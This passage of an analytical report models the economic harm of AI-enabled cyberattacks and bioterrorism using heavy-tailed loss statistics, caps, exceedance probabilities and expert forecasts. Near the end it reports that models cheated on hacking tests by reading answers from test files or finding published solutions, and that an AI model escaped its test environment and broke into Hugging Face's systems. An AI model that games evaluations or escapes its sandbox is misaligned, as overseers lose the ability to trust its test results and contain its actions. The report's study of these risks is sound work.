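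**Tapering** keeps the power law for most losses but makes the tail fall faster near H. A common version multiplies the chance of exceeding x by exp(−(x − u)/H). Losses above H are still possible but very rare, and the mean is about $92 million.

The fourth method is the **shadow mean**, which Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose for losses with a very distant cap. If the cap is far above any recorded loss, the data look the same with or without it, so an analyst who ignores the cap will wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. They object to truncation because it creates a "cliff" at H, where the probability suddenly drops to zero. Their method has three steps:

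1. Convert each loss Y into Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the smallest loss. Z has no upper limit.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto curve to the converted losses, which gives α and the scale β.
3. Convert back, using shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), where k = αβ/H and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate.

With H at $100 billion, the conversion turns a $1 billion loss into $1.005 billion, a $50 billion loss into $69 billion and a $99 billion loss into about $460 billion. It barely changes losses far below the cap but greatly increases those near it.

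| Method | Mean with a $100 billion cap | Mean with a $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | $71 million | $145 million |
| Tapering | $92 million | $186 million |
| Shadow mean | $92 million | $186 million |
| Counting larger losses as H | $103 million | $208 million |

Taleb and Cirillo expect truncation to give a higher mean than their method when α is below 1, but in this example their formula gives the higher one. Chen and colleagues warn that corrections like these often bring "great variability depending on the methodology used". Here the choice of method changes the mean by a factor of up to 1.5, while raising the cap tenfold doubles it under each method.

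The mean doubles because it grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), and 10^0.3 is about 2. The cap matters much less if α is 1 or more. With truncation, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion increases the mean from $316 million to $1 billion at α = 0.5, from $11.5 million to $13.8 million at α = 1, and from $4.7 million to $4.8 million at α = 1.25.

When α is 0.7, most of the average comes from losses that few people have seen. With truncation at $100 billion, the average is $71 million, and more than half of it comes from the one attack in 790 that costs over $10 billion. The cap also limits how much uplift raises the average. If AI made every attack twice as costly but the cap stayed the same, the average would rise only 1.6-fold, because the largest losses could not double.

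Insurers normally gain protection by covering many risks at once, but Chen and colleagues prove that spreading risks can make an insurer worse off even when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough.

### Where a cap comes from

The cap is easy to defend for some harms. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the upper limit on deaths in a pandemic. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the shadow mean to war deaths and, for lower thresholds, finds that it is almost three times the historical average. The historical average is lower because the record contains few of the very largest wars that the fitted tail allows.

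Taleb and Cirillo suggest a company's market value as the cap on its own losses. That could work for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, in which each victim has 75 to 250 employees. But a worm can hit hundreds of thousands of companies, so the cap on its total losses depends on how far it can spread and how much each infection costs.

Halstead and Righetti needed an upper limit of this kind for their model of computer worms. They began with three crude estimates of what the 2017 worms would have cost if they had spread worldwide without restraint:

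- **WannaCry without its kill switch.** The extrapolation described earlier reaches $3.9 trillion, by which time the worm would have infected about 400 million computers, roughly all those running a vulnerable version of Windows.
- **NotPetya's share of the economy.** Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. The same share of the world economy would be $408 billion.
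- **NotPetya's share of computers.** A Ukrainian official said that the worm destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million computers, at an assumed $500 each. Halstead and Righetti give the total as $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion. Either figure leaves out lost business.

Halstead and Righetti give two reasons to think the highest figures are too high. First, a worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect, which gives defenders time to disconnect systems and install patches. They think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. Second, damage may not grow in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it much less. Technicians can also reuse the same cleaning methods on millions of machines. Halstead and Righetti say this makes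 damage above $100 billion less plausible, but call that judgement a subjective guess.

They then compared these results with three scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019. In each one, a worm arrives in a phishing email, spreads through a company's network, encrypts files and emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books.

| | Scenario S1 | Scenario S2 | Scenario X1 |
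|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a targeted operating system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Losses at other companies and customers | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

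Most direct losses are lost productivity and consumption, and ransoms never exceed $2 billion. The scenarios cost about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected computer, far less than the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya. This difference explains much of the gap between the two approaches. In the WannaCry calculation, ten more hours of spread would infect 78 million computers and cost $674 billion. At $2,600 per computer, the same spread would cost about $200 billion.

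Halstead and Righetti used this evidence to estimate that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have caused around $100 billion in losses. Windows and network defences have improved since then, so they think $100 billion is near the upper end of what is feasible today, and they use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

There are good reasons to doubt that bound. The Lloyd's worm needs an employee to open a file, but a worm built on an elite exploit doesn't. Lloyd's assumes that a worm reaches 10–20% of the computers in most industries and little more than 40% in any, but NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at a Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected 90% at the telecoms company Telefónica. Lloyd's also does not explain in detail how it calculated the losses at other companies.

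More importantly, a cap should be an amount that losses cannot exceed, but the worst Lloyd's scenario, which Lloyd's calls unlikely but plausible, is above $150 billion. AI could also raise the largest possible loss. Halstead and Righetti point out that it could help attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch, find flaws that have no patch, and give such worms to people who want to destroy as much as possible. In their survey, the median respondents put the chance of at least $1 trillion in worm damage at around 0.1% a year, which a $150 billion cap per worm practically rules out.

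The choice of cap affects the average less than these disagreements suggest. In the example with α = 0.7, truncating losses at the lowest Lloyd's total gives a mean of $68 million, truncating at the highest gives $88 million, and truncating at the $3.9 trillion extrapolation gives $219 million. The largest cap is 46 times the smallest, but its mean is only about three times as high.

### Reporting probabilities instead of an average

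An analyst can avoid much of this problem by reporting an exceedance probability, such as the chance that at least one attack in a year costs more than $1 billion. If λ large losses happen in an average year, and they are independent, this chance is

1 − exp(−λ × (u/x)^α)

The table uses the earlier example of 20 losses above $1 million a year. The probabilities and the largest losses have no cap.

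| Reported figure | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 55% | 18% | 6% |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 15% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a loss above $10 billion | 3% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Year's largest loss, exceeded every other year | $122 million | $29 million | $15 million |
| Year's largest loss, exceeded one year in 100 | $52 billion | $2 billion | $440 million |
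| Average yearly harm, $100 billion cap | $1.4 billion | $230 million | $94 million |
| Average yearly harm, $1 trillion cap | $2.9 billion | $276 million | $97 million |

At α = 0.7, the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 14.7% with no cap, 14.6% with a $1 trillion cap and 14.1% with a $100 billion cap. But the average loss doubles when the cap rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People who disagree about the largest possible loss can therefore still agree about the chance of a billion-dollar loss.

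Analysts still need to agree about α. The chance of a billion-dollar loss is about 40 times higher at α = 0.7 than at α = 1.25, so an analyst should show the result for several tails. A **loss curve** plots the chance of exceeding each loss amount. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is almost a straight line with slope −α where the probabilities are small, and plotting several tails on one chart shows how quickly the estimates separate as losses grow.

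If decision-makers want a single number, the analyst can weight the tails by plausibility and average the probabilities they give. With equal weights, the three tails give a 5.7% chance of a billion-dollar loss. This average always exists because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, whereas an average of expected losses may not.

Quantiles, such as the loss exceeded in one year out of 100, are less stable. They range from $440 million to $52 billion in the table, and truncation at $100 billion cuts the highest one to $26 billion. Expected shortfall, a common measure in finance, is worse because it is the average of all losses beyond a quantile, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. Taleb and Cirillo give a formula for it under a cap, but the result again depends on the cap.

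An analyst who needs an average can limit it to the range of losses that the records cover. At α = 0.7, losses of up to $10 billion add about $690 million to the average year, and there is a 3% chance each year of a larger one. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting the $1.4 billion average, which combines data on ordinary attacks with a guess about $100 billion attacks as if the two were equally reliable.

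### Harm levels in laws and company frameworks

Exceedance probabilities fit the newest state laws well, because those laws define catastrophe by the size of a single event. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced AI model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

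New York first set its level at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's levels and doesn't count a fall in share value as damage. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that enforcement starts on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These levels may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

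Neither the California nor the New York law gives a probability. In the example, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is between 0.4% and 15%, and a developer could argue that 0.4% is not "material". The laws also cover only certain kinds of incident. They cover a cyberattack only if the AI acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which criminals direct an AI tool step by step, as in most misuse models, may therefore fall outside the definition even if it causes $10 billion in damage.

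Companies mostly set their limits differently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, collected the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published by January 2026. These are some of them:

| Company | What triggers extra safeguards | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | None |
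| Amazon ("Critical") | A moderately skilled person can find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | None |
| Google ("Critical") | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Particular outcomes, such as automated attacks on well-defended networks or large-scale fraud | None |

Google's threshold is the closest to the risk equation, but it depends on expected harm, which may be infinite unless someone caps the largest loss. Amazon's threshold describes an ability much like the one in GovAI's worm survey, where Halstead and Righetti estimated that such an ability would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. A model of this kind can therefore show roughly how much harm a capability threshold allows.

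Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for lacking specific threat models and government thresholds for being vague. They want quantitative thresholds, so that developers know when they are getting close, and recommend Bayesian networks rather than a single number. These networks represent a risk as linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables before it. In a phishing network, for example, the quality of AI-written emails would affect how many people click, which would affect how many companies the attackers break into. When a new test shows that a model writes better emails, the analyst updates that variable and the network recalculates the rest.

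This approach could give the chance that losses exceed a given amount, and it shows which piece of evidence changed the result. However, it cannot supply evidence about the tail, so if the last variable in the network is damage, someone still has to judge how likely the largest losses are.

### One incident or a whole year

Some frameworks have instead used a damage level of around $100 billion, which an analyst could compare with the total harm AI adds in a year. The same AI system can pass a limit on yearly harm and fail a limit on single incidents, or the reverse. Suppose AI helps criminals steal $50,000 from each of 100,000 small companies every year. The yearly harm is $5 billion, but each incident is far below California's $1 billion limit. Now suppose AI makes possible a $2 billion attack that happens once every 50 years. It adds only $40 million to the average yearly harm, but the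 attack causes twice the damage set by California's limit.

To test a model against a limit per incident, an analyst needs the yearly number of large events and the tail above the limit, but not the thousands of ordinary thefts. A limit on yearly harm also requires an estimate of those thefts and of any tendency for attacks to become more frequent and more costly at the same time. It also requires a baseline of current cybercrime damage, which GovAI estimates at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

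The limit per incident is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one incident. If attackers use one flaw in shared software to take $1 million from each of 5,000 companies, that could count as one loss of $5 billion or as 5,000 losses far below the limit. The definitions in the two state laws do not cover how to group such attacks. The model and the test have to count incidents in the same way, just as they have to use the same units for the risk factors.

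### Whether to publish the numbers at all

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that numbers for deeply uncertain risks can give a misleading sense of precision. Their own model produces wide intervals, but all of them depend on the assumption that no worm costs more than $150 billion. That limit is based partly on a subjective guess, and the intervals do not account for the chance that the guess is wrong.

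People can also repeat published numbers without their caveats. The unexplained $65 billion figure for the SoBig worm still appears in lists of the costliest attacks. When Ukraine's finance minister published his estimate for NotPetya, the head of the country's cyber police said in the same article that such calculations were "rather arbitrary". An estimate of harm from AI misuse could spread in the same way, and a company or regulator could quote whichever end of the range suited it.

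Halstead and Righetti, on the other hand, argue that explicit assumptions and rough estimates are better than qualitative judgement alone, particularly for decisions about safeguards. Those decisions imply a view about the size of the harm, even if nobody writes it down. A developer that releases a model because it falls short of "severe scale" has already estimated the harm, but outsiders cannot check the estimate. Asking for numbers also reveals disagreements that words can hide. Two experts might both call a criminal worm "unlikely" when one means 4% and the other means 30%.

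There is a strong case for publishing an order of magnitude, a ratio between two scenarios, or a probability calculated under several tails. The case for publishing a single average is much weaker when α may be below 1, because a different cap could double the average. Halstead and Righetti published their data and simulation code, so a reader who thinks their $150 billion cap is too low can raise it and rerun the model.

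## When past losses stop describing future attacks

Every actuarial tool described so far assumes that next year's losses come from the same process as the losses on record. Cybercrime breaks this assumption even without AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them. A company that still has its files doesn't have to restore them, so the $650,000 in recovery costs in SaferAI's ransomware baseline may be too high for such attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may be out of date.

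### What AI could change

AI could change the loss process in at least four ways, and each affects the number, typical size and tail of large losses differently.

| Change | Number of large losses | Typical size | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attackers using known methods | Rises | About the same | About the same |
| Attacks on bigger or better defended targets | Rises a little | Rises | Heavier if the biggest targets used to be out of reach |
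| Faster spread from victim to victim | About the same | Rises | Heavier |
| Stronger defence | Falls | Falls if victims recover faster | Heavier if it mostly stops ordinary attacks |

The effect of faster spread follows from a simple model. Suppose that the number of victims of a worm doubles at regular intervals, and that defenders are equally likely to stop it in any given hour. The number of victims then follows a power law with

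α = doubling time / (0.693 × average duration)

If victims double every day and the average worm lasts 1.8 days, the tail exponent α is 0.8, which is within the range that Henderson and colleagues measured for events with many victims. About one worm in 1,600 would reach 10,000 victims. If AI halved the doubling time, α would fall to 0.4 and one worm in 40 would reach that size. If defenders also used AI to stop worms twice as fast, α would return to 0.8. The tail therefore depends on how fast worms spread relative to how fast defenders stop them, and past losses reflect only the relative speeds at the time.

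Better defences can make the tail heavier even as they reduce harm. Suppose ordinary attacks cause 20 losses above $1 million a year, with α = 1.25, and a rarer kind of attack causes one a year, with α = 0.7. If better defences halve the number of ordinary losses but don't affect the rarer kind, the number of losses above $1 million falls by almost half, but the number above $1 billion falls by only 15%.

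Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The evidence on this is mixed. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could exploit and repair 40 flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485 each. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, and Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents did about equally well at both tasks. But users have to install a repair, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Claude Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch.

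### Letting the tail change

One response is to let the tail index depend on time or on another variable, as Malavasi and colleagues did with company characteristics. For instance, an analyst could fit

ln α = a + b × year

and check whether b is negative. This takes a lot of data. Suppose α fell from 1.0 to 0.8 at a known date. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an analyst would need about 250 large losses from before that date and 250 from after it. At 20 large losses a year, that is about 12 years on each side. If α fell gradually by the same amount, the analyst would need about 1,500 losses, or 75 years of records.

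Replacing the year with a measure of AI capability does not help much. Company size differs between victims in the same year, so its effect is visible in a single year's data. AI capability is nearly the same for every victim at a given time, and it has risen alongside other changes in cybercrime. An analyst could hardly separate its effect from that of companies moving their data to the cloud, for example.

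Credibility weighting, a standard actuarial method, combines a new record with older data or with judgement:

estimate = Z × new record + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate, with Z = t / (t + K)

Here t is the number of years in the new record, and K is the year-to-year variance divided by the variance of the earlier estimate. Suppose experts expect 40 large losses a year once criminals use a new AI system, with a standard deviation of 20, and the first year has 25. If attacks are independent, K is 0.1, so the new record gets 91% of the weight and the estimate falls to about 26. If attacks cluster as in the earlier negative binomial example, the new record gets 43% of the weight and the estimate is about 34.

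A single year is therefore informative about the number of losses. But the formula doesn't work for the average size of a loss when losses follow a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less. The variance is then infinite, which makes K infinite, so the formula gives the new record no weight, however long it is.

### Expert priors on the tail

Experts' views about the tail can enter the calculation as a Bayesian prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new data. For a Pareto tail, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After n losses above the threshold u, the estimate is

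α = (a + n) / (b + Σ ln(xᵢ/u))

Suppose an expert's answers to the tail question imply an α of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then a = (0.8/0.2)² = 16 and b = 0.8/0.2² = 20, so the opinion carries as much weight as 16 recorded losses. The ten losses in the worked example gave an α of 1.25 on their own, and combining them with the prior gives 0.93. After 200 losses with the same average logarithm, the estimate would be 1.2, and the expert's opinion would have little effect.

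The prior has a much larger effect on the estimated chance of a disaster. Based on the ten losses alone, about one in 320 losses above $10 million would exceed $1 billion. With the prior, and allowing for the remaining uncertainty about α, the estimate is about one in 50. Without a cap on losses, the expected loss is infinite, because a gamma prior always gives some probability to values of α below 1.

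This method also makes it easy to give experts too much weight. If nine experts all gave the answer above and the analyst treated them as independent, their opinions would count as much as 144 recorded losses. If all nine had read the same few reports, they should count for much less.

### Adding attacks that have not happened

Priors adjust the shape of a curve fitted to past attacks. If AI makes possible a kind of attack that the record does not contain, the analyst can add it as a separate scenario:

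losses above x per year = fitted curve + yearly probability of each scenario that costs more than x

In the example with 20 large losses a year and α = 1.25, the fitted curve gives a 0.02% yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion. If the analyst adds a worm that would cost $100 billion and has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year, the chance of a loss above $10 billion rises to 0.52%. Expected harm from large losses rises from $100 million a year to $600 million, so this one judgement accounts for most of both figures. The analyst can add the worm without any loss record, but it would take about 600 years without such a worm to reject the estimate at the usual 5% level.

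Scenarios have so much influence that it matters who writes them and who assigns the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose separating the two jobs, a process they call dark speculation. It is modelled on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres northeast. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims.

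For AI, the process would repeat these steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and its cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for kinds of events that have already happened.
4. The agency adds the expected losses from imagined and observed events.
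5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then starts on the next story.

An analyst who does not write scenarios may still notice a share π of the events that scenarios would identify. If such an event has a yearly rate λ and an average cost ξ, that analyst's estimate of yearly losses is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For the worm above, λ × ξ is $500 million a year, so an analyst who would have noticed a fifth of such risks underestimates losses by $400 million a year.

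This result measures error against the process's own estimate and assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimate the risk from the worm, the analyst who ignored it may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues expect separating the roles to limit this problem, since underwriters can judge a frightening story sceptically when they did not write it. They also think detailed stories help prevention, because a story that depends on one step, such as a criminal gaining access to a laboratory, shows where someone could intervene.

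The proposal assumes that each kind of event has a finite average cost, but most of the tails fitted to cyber losses have no finite average. It also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks often follow one another after someone discovers a new exploit. The estimate would count the same worm twice if two scenarios described versions of it. Carpenter and colleagues also note that writers may prefer dramatic or familiar disasters, and that criminals could learn from published scenarios. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, partly because a misaligned AI system could otherwise choose actions that nobody had prepared for. They report no trial of the process and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

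### How long a doubling could stay hidden

SaferAI and GovAI appear to disagree about whether real losses can test a misuse model. In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical prediction is easier to check than a word like "significantly". They say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly estimates of harm show no effect, researchers can review the model. GovAI's summary of the $500 billion estimate, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, says that loss data are too incomplete and ambiguous to show incremental increases caused by AI directly.

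Both can be right, because one is about a tenfold rise and the other is about increases of around 20%. The next table considers a doubling in the number of attacks, which lies between them. It shows how many years of records an analyst would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It uses the earlier example of 20 losses above $1 million a year, and assumes that attacks are independent and that the analyst knows the old rate exactly.

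| Losses counted | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Above $10 million | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Above $100 million | 11 years | 45 years | 140 years |
| Above $1 billion | 57 years | 450 years | 2,500 years |

In every case, the analyst has to wait until the old rate would have produced about nine losses. If the analyst also has to estimate the old rate from an equally long earlier period, the wait is about twice as long. If attacks cluster as in the negative binomial example, detecting a doubling in the rate of losses above $1 million takes three or four years instead of five months.

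Comparing total damage works much worse than counting losses for detecting a change in the number of attacks. Suppose α is 0.7, losses have no cap, and an analyst compares two periods of equal length. The second total will be at least double the first about 30% of the time even if nothing has changed, and lower than the first about 24% of the time even if the number of attacks has doubled. Longer periods don't help when α is below 1, because the largest loss grows along with the total. A tenfold rise in attacks is easier to detect, since the second total would be lower only about 4% of the time.

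SaferAI's test can therefore work for a tenfold rise, but only if the loss data cover the same attacks as the model. A tenfold rise in its ransomware scenario would add about $940 million a year, only 0.2% of GovAI's global estimate. Even a clear failure would be hard to interpret, because the model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system. Damage could stay flat because safeguards worked or because criminals were slow to adopt the system. Murray and colleagues say that scarce data on AI-linked harm make their models hard to validate.

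Changes in the share of victims who report can also hide a real effect or create a false one. If 10% of American victims complained to the FBI one year and 12% the next, recorded losses would rise by 20% with no change in crime. A real rise of that size would cross the $100 billion threshold discussed earlier.

For this reason, GovAI recommends watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals discussing AI tools in their forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. The price of exploits could be another sign. Halstead and Righetti report that the broker Crowdfense raised its highest offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million, which many experts attribute to companies making their products harder to hack. If AI made elite exploits easy to produce, prices should eventually fall, and the fall could be visible years before the losses. But prices also depend on government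 demand, so a fall would not prove that AI was the cause.

### The 2025 forecasts and the models of 2026

Until there is enough loss data to test the forecasts, analysts can at least check whether AI capabilities have developed as the forecasts assumed. SaferAI's models describe two levels of AI capability. The first, the state of the art in October 2025, is an AI that solved 55% of the puzzles in Cybench and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench. The second, "saturated", is an AI that reliably solves everything in both.

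The Cybench part of the saturated case came true within about six months. In April, Anthropic (2026) published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Section 3*, a copy of the card's chapter on hacking, gives the share of Cybench puzzles that each model solved in a single attempt: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles and no longer considers the benchmark informative about its best models.

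The evidence for BountyBench is indirect. SaferAI's 12.5% is the score on the hardest of the benchmark's three tasks, finding a flaw without being told where it is. Models now do this in widely used software. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source programs, and 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Fourteen of the 22 were serious, about a fifth of the number of serious Firefox flaws fixed in the previous year.

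An analyst using SaferAI's models today should therefore start from the saturated estimates for the factors tied to Cybench. But SaferAI's models have no level above saturation, so further AI progress cannot raise their estimates. Later AI models have continued to improve. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Claude Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them.

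High test scores can also overstate a model's hacking skill. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked how they had passed. In 37.1% of the passes, the model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An explicit ban with warnings reduced cheating but did not end it. A criminal's target has no published solution, so a score that includes cheating is a poor guide to the chance that an attack succeeds. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, but Kouremetis concludes that the true rate is an order of magnitude higher. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's Cybench score without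 an audit for cheating.

Models still have a lot of room to improve on harder tests. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives models 100 simulated websites and services based on real flaws, without source code or hints, and counts a success only when a model completes all four stages of an attack. In late November, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. BB Arena sells similar exercises for training AI, so it benefits if they are hard for models. The result understates the best AI available, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 performs substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its published hacking tests.

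The worm survey also forecast when AI would put elite exploits within reach of moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while their chapter on current models gives 2032 and 2030 for the first wave. In 2026, Mythos came close in some respects when it built an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gave full remote control of a machine without a password or any action by the user. But an elite exploit also has to work on more than 10 million systems, and FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of the world's servers.

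The survey question is also about what ordinary hackers can do with the model, whereas Anthropic's results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only about 150 vetted organisations, so most hackers could not try it. Testing the forecast properly would require a study in which moderately skilled hackers use such a model for three months.

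If the capability did arrive in 2026, both groups would have forecast it too late, though not necessarily carelessly, because a median of 2031 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. At the $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the study's model, five extra years would add $5 billion to $50 billion in expected damage from worms. This assumes, as the survey did, that the AI was freely available without safeguards.

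Attacks have also changed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment, found new flaws by itself and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and urges faster spending on it, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, the July incident does not fit the risk equation, since no criminal chose the target or launched the attempt.

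Loss records cannot yet show whether these changes have raised the damage. The FBI's $16.6 billion total, NetDiligence's claims and the multi-victim events collected by Henderson and colleagues cover nothing after 2024. Losses in 2025 also came before Mythos Preview, so 2026 is the first year whose losses could reflect models of its strength. If the number of large losses doubled that year and attacks clustered as in the example, the doubling would become clear around 2029 or 2030.

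## Biological misuse, where there are almost no cases to fit

Bioterrorism has left almost no loss records, compared with thousands for cybercrime. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a review of biological attacks by terrorists from 1970 to 2019, which killed nine people, five of them through the 2001 anthrax letters. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic, the outcome that could kill millions. Analysts therefore rely on forecasts and on data about events that might be similar, such as bombings and natural pandemics.

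### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for scenarios in which AI had reached a specific ability by early 2026.

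| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA must screen orders and customers | 0.4% |

The median expert thus expected the two safeguards to remove almost 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the AI scenarios.

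Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Based on the experts' answers, the relevant estimate was therefore 1.5%, not 0.3%. But someone who thinks an ability is five years away may imagine it arriving together with many other advances, and might give a lower estimate after learning that it already exists.

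The medians are also less precise than they look. The median estimate is lower if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if there were a high test score, though the first would seem to be stronger evidence of danger. The institute's summary gives confidence intervals only for the median, which measure how precisely the survey estimated it rather than how much the experts disagreed.

Disagreements were larger in an earlier tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the tournament's final forecasts, which participants made after discussing the questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and the median expert gave a 1.22% chance. For 2050, the figures were 1.5% and 8%.

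### An estimate that depends on a hypothetical trial

Righetti's own estimate covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start and that kill at least 10,000 people. He multiplies the number of people with the education and money to try by the share who could make a known virus, the share who would also succeed outside a controlled setting, and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does.

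His AI scenario assumes that, in a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and that a panel of security experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The table gives his estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | AI scenario, no extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
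| "Expected deaths" per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. But his "expected deaths" are the medians of his simulated totals, not the averages. If the totals are roughly lognormal, the intervals imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, or more than $400 billion at his value per life.

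He compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI scenario exceeds the threshold for deaths by either figure, but only the average clearly exceeds the threshold for damage. Neither figure describes a typical year, because the model counts only epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, and almost every year would have none.

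Righetti's estimated chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold partly because he assumes that AI would double the share of science graduates and less-educated people who try to cause one. He reasons that more people attempt something that is likely to work, a link SaferAI left out of its cyber models. Multiplying his central values with and without this assumption shows that it accounts for almost half of the increase.

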